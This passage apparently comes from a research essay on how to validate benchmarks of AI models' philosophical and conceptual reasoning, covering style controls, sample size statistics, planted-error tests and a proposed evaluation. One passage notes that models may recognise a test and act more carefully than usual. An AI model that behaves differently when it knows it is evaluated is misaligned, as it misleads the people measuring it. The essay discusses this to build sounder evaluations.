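A judge that could only tell whether a model had written each critique might score quite well on LMCA, so a valid test needs to control for style separately. One editor, or one language model, could rewrite every critique in the same tone and at a similar length. Rewriting can fix a muddled argument or weaken a good one, so someone has to compare a sample with the originals. If raters can still guess better than chance who wrote the critiques, some clues remain. Researchers should also write a simple program that predicts the experts' ratings from features such as length and vocabulary. Unless a model scores well above this program, its score is poor evidence that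 it followed the arguments.

### New items and several prompts

Researchers have to request access to LMCA, which makes it less likely that models have trained on it by accident. However, its makers have begun to train models on it deliberately. A central question in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* is whether the experts' ratings can improve models' conceptual abilities as well as measure them. Training may be a good use of the ratings, but a developer who trains on them needs other items, preferably rated by other people, to find out whether the model has improved.

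Keeping items private doesn't fully protect them. As Bean and colleagues point out, developers who spend years trying to raise their scores on a benchmark end up choosing methods that suit it, even if no model trains on the items. Many of LMCA's texts also come from published books, and a model may have read the standard replies to them. A test therefore needs a regular supply of newly written arguments, some on questions philosophers haven't discussed yet. Arguments that take some explaining are best, because a rater can easily read a simple good point into a vague critique. Cooper and colleagues found that models sometimes seemed to make a correct point by accident, then wrote something that showed they hadn't understood it.

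Kierans and colleagues found that changing the instructions can greatly raise or lower a model's score. Using several prompts written by different people would keep one awkward instruction from determining the result. The average score over prompts estimates what an ordinary user would get, and the score on the best prompt better estimates what the model can do. Researchers should choose the best prompt on separate practice items, because if they choose it on the test items, its score will partly reflect luck.

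### How many items

LMCA scores are correlations, which are imprecise in small samples. The usual way to find the margin of error is to convert the correlation r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

With n independent items, the 95% interval for z is

z ± 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3)

and its two ends then have to be converted back to correlations.

With 50 items, the confidence interval for an observed correlation of 0.75 runs from about 0.60 to 0.85. A model with an observed score of 75 could therefore be anywhere from mediocre to as good as a perfect judge, since LMCA's estimated ceiling is 85. With 1,000 items, the interval narrows to 0.72 to 0.78.

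These intervals assume that the errors on different items are unrelated, which is untrue for critiques of the same position text. A rater who misreads the text may misjudge all of its critiques, and so may a model that has missed the author's point. A rater who dislikes the conclusion may overrate every attack on it. If there are m critiques per text and ρ is the correlation between the errors on two critiques of the same text, then n critiques carry about as much information as this many independent items:

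n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The 52 LMCA critiques that several people rated cover only 19 texts. If ρ is 0.3, they give about as much information as 34 independent critiques, and the interval around 0.75 widens to between 0.55 and 0.87. At the same ρ, 1,000 critiques of just ten texts would be equivalent to about 33 independent ones, while two critiques for each of 500 texts would be equivalent to about 770. To estimate the margin of error without guessing ρ, researchers can repeatedly draw random samples of whole texts, instead of single critiques, and recalculate the score each time.

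Adding items doesn't make up for having too few raters. If one person rates 1,000 critiques, the result is a precise estimate of how well the model agrees with that person.

### Work that doesn't start with someone else's critique

Since judging arguments and writing them are separate skills, models should also have to write critiques and decide which weakness in an argument matters most.

Extrapolation also requires scores on several different tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls for AI benchmarks to have the same convergent and discriminant evidence that psychologists expect of tests for people. Few tests of conceptual reasoning exist, and the same small team made all three in the Conceptual Reasoning Index. A test made by other people in another format would provide much better evidence than LMCA's own results if it ranked models of similar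 general ability in the same order as LMCA.

None of this shows whether a model will use the skill when nobody asks for it. Carlsmith recommends collecting examples of philosophy "in practice", where an agent has to extend a concept to a new case during a task. A test could hide a bad argument in a practical request. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a hospital's plan for allocating organs, and the plan might shift from "patients who would benefit most" to "patients who deserve it most". In a separate conversation, the same model would get the same passage with an instruction to look for flaws. If it pointed out the shift 90% of the time when told to look and 30% of the time otherwise, the 90% would measure its capability, and the 60-point difference would reflect its disposition to use that capability without being asked.

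Models may recognize such a request as a test and be more careful than usual. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, told their agents about the evaluation, partly because they think hiding one from capable models is increasingly infeasible. A small gap in an unasked test is therefore weaker evidence than a large one. Real requests from users who agreed to share their conversations would be better material, but nobody would know in advance which ones contained a bad argument.

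### Candidates for an outside criterion

A test could meet all the requirements so far and still measure only a taste that philosophers of every camp share. To rule that out, researchers need a criterion that doesn't depend on ratings of arguments.

One possible test uses conceptual disputes that were later settled. In 1970 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed that the probability of "if A, then B" is the probability of B given A, which fits most people's intuitions. In 1976 David Lewis proved that this can't hold except in trivial cases. Researchers could show a model the arguments from before the proof and see which side it favours. But the training data of current models includes discussions of Lewis's proof, and a model trained only on older text would probably be too weak for us to learn much about current models from it. Few conceptual disputes end in a proof, and doing well on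 those that do might only take mathematical skill.

Far more disputes end in consensus. Logical positivists held that a claim is meaningless unless observation or logic could verify it, and Bentham's Bulldog says philosophers now plausibly know that this view is false. Carlsmith is more doubtful about such cases. We can observe that philosophers have reached a consensus, but that doesn't show they are right, and a view can also lose its supporters because they retire or find it boring.

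Carlsmith thinks philosophy may be harder to check than other kinds of conceptual work. In ethics, no event ever shows who was right. Nobody can yet check a forecast about the next decade of AI either, but people testing reasoning about AI strategy could grade forecasts made ten years ago and examine how arguments for the safety of less dangerous systems held up.

Planting errors in arguments gives a test known answers without waiting for history to settle them. The test-maker adds an error to a sound argument, for example by changing the meaning of a key word halfway through, and the model has to find it. The test also needs the original sound arguments, because a model that objects to everything would find 100% of the errors. Subtracting the rate of false alarms from the rate of errors found corrects for this. A model that finds the error in 90% of flawed arguments but also reports an error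 in 50% of sound ones scores 40 points, while a model that objects to everything scores zero.

Two philosophers with opposing views should confirm that each planted error is an error and that the original argument doesn't have it. Even then, these items only cover errors that someone thought to plant. They don't test whether a model can weigh two sound objections, and a model could find every planted error while being a poor judge of which questions are worth asking.

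### Research that experts rejected

Success in real research is the criterion closest to what AI developers care about. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, were weakest at the parts of research that rely on judgment. Cooper and colleagues quote a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covering February to March 2026. METR found that agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts, but were exceptionally strong on problems where they could easily try many approaches and check their progress.

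Kirgis and colleagues tested this more directly. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the kind a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6.

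The papers got a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem themselves. Their initial hypotheses resembled those of the original authors. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

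An AI reviewer that the agent could consult made much the same criticism of that paper. Across both projects, the AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts found, but they listed the fatal ones among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. The agents usually added caveats instead of starting again. This matters for test design because a model could be good at finding objections, and even at rating them one at a time, and still not abandon a project when an objection is fatal.

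The original authors knew that AI agents had written the papers, and each had already answered the question differently, so they may have been harsher than blind reviewers. Still, both were confident in their verdicts, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all the failures. Two projects are too few to show how often agents fail. The rejections are best read as a result about the agents of mid-2026, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

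Blind review by a conference would remove the reviewers' bias, but it would let developers submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 25% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 94% chance of getting at least one accepted. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting every project.

Validating a test against research success would also require data from many models. If LMCA scores and research grades for ten models correlated at 0.5, the 95% interval would run from −0.19 to 0.86, so the true relationship could be very strong or absent. Even a clear correlation would not show which skill was responsible. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or had become stuck on their first ideas.

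### Shulman's proposal

According to Bentham's Bulldog, Carl Shulman proposes using checkable questions to choose a way of reasoning, then trusting it on questions that nobody can check. Developers would train several very capable AI systems to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or sets of principles for forming beliefs. The systems might differ in how much weight they give intuitions, whether they prefer simple theories or a closer fit to the data, and whether they rely on intuitions about particular cases or about general principles.

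The developers would then compare the systems' success in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. The systems with the best records would answer philosophical questions, either individually or with their answers combined. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is arguably the most promising plan for getting AI to reason well about philosophy.

In Kane's terms, the proposal depends entirely on extrapolation from checkable questions to the rest, and Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the skill may not transfer. Success in science may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions, which good reasoning would not supply. Bentham's Bulldog replies that training might improve the intuitions too. For example, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligent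 system presumably wouldn't make that mistake.

That reply covers only errors that also show up in checkable questions. A forecaster who neglects scale will make bad forecasts, so the contest would expose the habit. But suppose two systems have constitutions that treat evidence the same way and differ only in how much weight they give the intuition that pushing someone in front of a trolley is wrong. Both systems would do equally well in physics and forecasting, so the contest would give no reason to prefer either one's ethics.

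The evidence on transfer is mixed. METR found that agents can excel at checkable problems while their judgment lags, and in 2025 extra training on such problems barely improved models' ability to judge philosophical arguments. But models that are better overall tend to score higher on LMCA.

Researchers could test the proposal without knowing any philosophical truths. They could choose the best constitution using mathematics and physics alone, then see whether it also does best at a very different task with checkable answers, such as predicting which historical explanations would hold up after new documents were discovered. If the constitutions that did best in one field were no better than average in the next, there would be little reason to trust them in philosophy. The proposal would look much stronger if they kept doing best as the fields became less alike, although extending the result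 to ethics would still be an extrapolation.

### Philosophers as test-takers

Nobody seems to have published scores for a group of outside philosophers on LMCA, ACCoRD or DTBench.

Such a study would be cheap compared with training a model. Rating a short critique takes 5 to 15 minutes, so 30 philosophers could each rate 60 critiques in about ten hours. Their scores would help to show what LMCA measures:

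- If they scored around 70, they would agree with LMCA's raters about as well as those raters seem to agree with each other. The ratings would then reflect something that philosophers in general can recognize.
- If they scored much lower but agreed closely with one another, LMCA would mostly be measuring the taste of the people who made it.
- If they agreed neither with LMCA's raters nor with one another, the fault might lie in the rubric, or the sceptic might be right that there is little to measure.

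Graduates in other subjects with equally good verbal skills should take the test too, for comparison.

Human scores would also help interpret the models' scores, but only if both groups were scored on the same items against the same standard. A model that matched LMCA's ratings better than the philosophers did might have done so by learning the preferences of LMCA's makers. If it also matched the philosophers' average rating better than individual philosophers did, that would be strong evidence that it judges critiques well. ACCoRD would be harder to use for comparing humans with models, because people remember their earlier answers and can adjust later ones to fit.

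### A proposed evaluation

The design below is this reference's own proposal. Nobody has tried it, and the numbers are starting points that a pilot study should revise.

| Part | Items | Standard | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging | 900 critiques of 300 new position texts | Average of six experts' ratings | A program that sees only length and vocabulary |
| Finding errors | 100 arguments, each in a sound and a damaged version | The planted error | False alarms on the sound versions |
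| Noticing unasked | The same 100 pairs, inside practical requests | Whether the system raises the error | False alarms on the sound versions |
| Writing | 60 new position texts, for which the system names the most important weakness and writes a critique | Blind comparison with philosophers' critiques | One style for all critiques |
| Research | The central questions of 10 unpublished conceptual papers | Grades from the original authors and two blind experts | Answers by human researchers with the same time limit |

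The 24 raters for the judging part would be philosophers who don't work for an AI developer or with the test-makers. They would state their views on each topic beforehand, and three raters from each side of the dispute would score every critique. Each rater would make 225 of the 5,400 ratings, which would take about 38 hours at ten minutes per rating. They would work alone from a fixed rubric and discuss only a random tenth of the items afterwards.

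If one rater's reliability is 0.37, as it was for the intelligence reports, the average of six raters would have a reliability of about 0.78, and a perfect judge's scores would correlate with that average at about 0.88. With three critiques per text and a ρ of 0.3, the 900 critiques would be equivalent to about 560 independent ones, and a correlation of 0.75 would have an interval of about 0.71 to 0.78.

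People would write half of the critiques and models from several companies the other half, and an editor would rewrite them all in one style. The test-makers would keep every item private, replace a third of them each year and never use any for training. Each model would answer each item five times under each of three prompts, written by different people. Every planted error would appear in both a direct question and a practical request, always in separate conversations. The difference between how often a model reports the error in each case would measure its disposition to point out errors without being asked.

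The human test-takers would be twenty philosophers who aren't raters and twenty graduates in other subjects whose verbal scores are similar to the philosophers'. Each person would rate one critique of each of 60 texts and look for errors in 20 arguments.

Before collecting any data, the researchers would publish the results that would count against the test:

- The average ratings from the two sides correlate below 0.5. With three raters on each side and a reliability of 0.37 for one rater, they should correlate at about 0.64 if both sides apply the same standards.
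- The philosophers do no better than the other graduates.
- The program that sees only style comes within 0.10 of the best model's correlation.
- Among models with similar scores in mathematics and coding, those that judge critiques better don't write better ones.

The five parts should have separate scores, because a company choosing a research assistant may care most about writing, while one worried about bad advice may care most about what a system notices without being asked. The report for each model should also include how often work with similar scores held up, because a correlation can understate how useful a test is. In a 2008 study by Bridgeman and colleagues, SAT scores explained only about 12% of the variance in college grades among students who had high grades at school. Yet 73% of those with the highest SAT scores finished college with a grade average of at least 3.5, compared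 with 22% of those with the lowest.

Good results on all five parts would justify letting a model make small research decisions, but not letting it run a research programme. The company would then have to record the model's decisions and have experts review a random sample without knowing whether a model or a person had made them. If the experts found no serious mistakes in 100 decisions, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 3%, and that figure would apply only to decisions like the ones they had reviewed.
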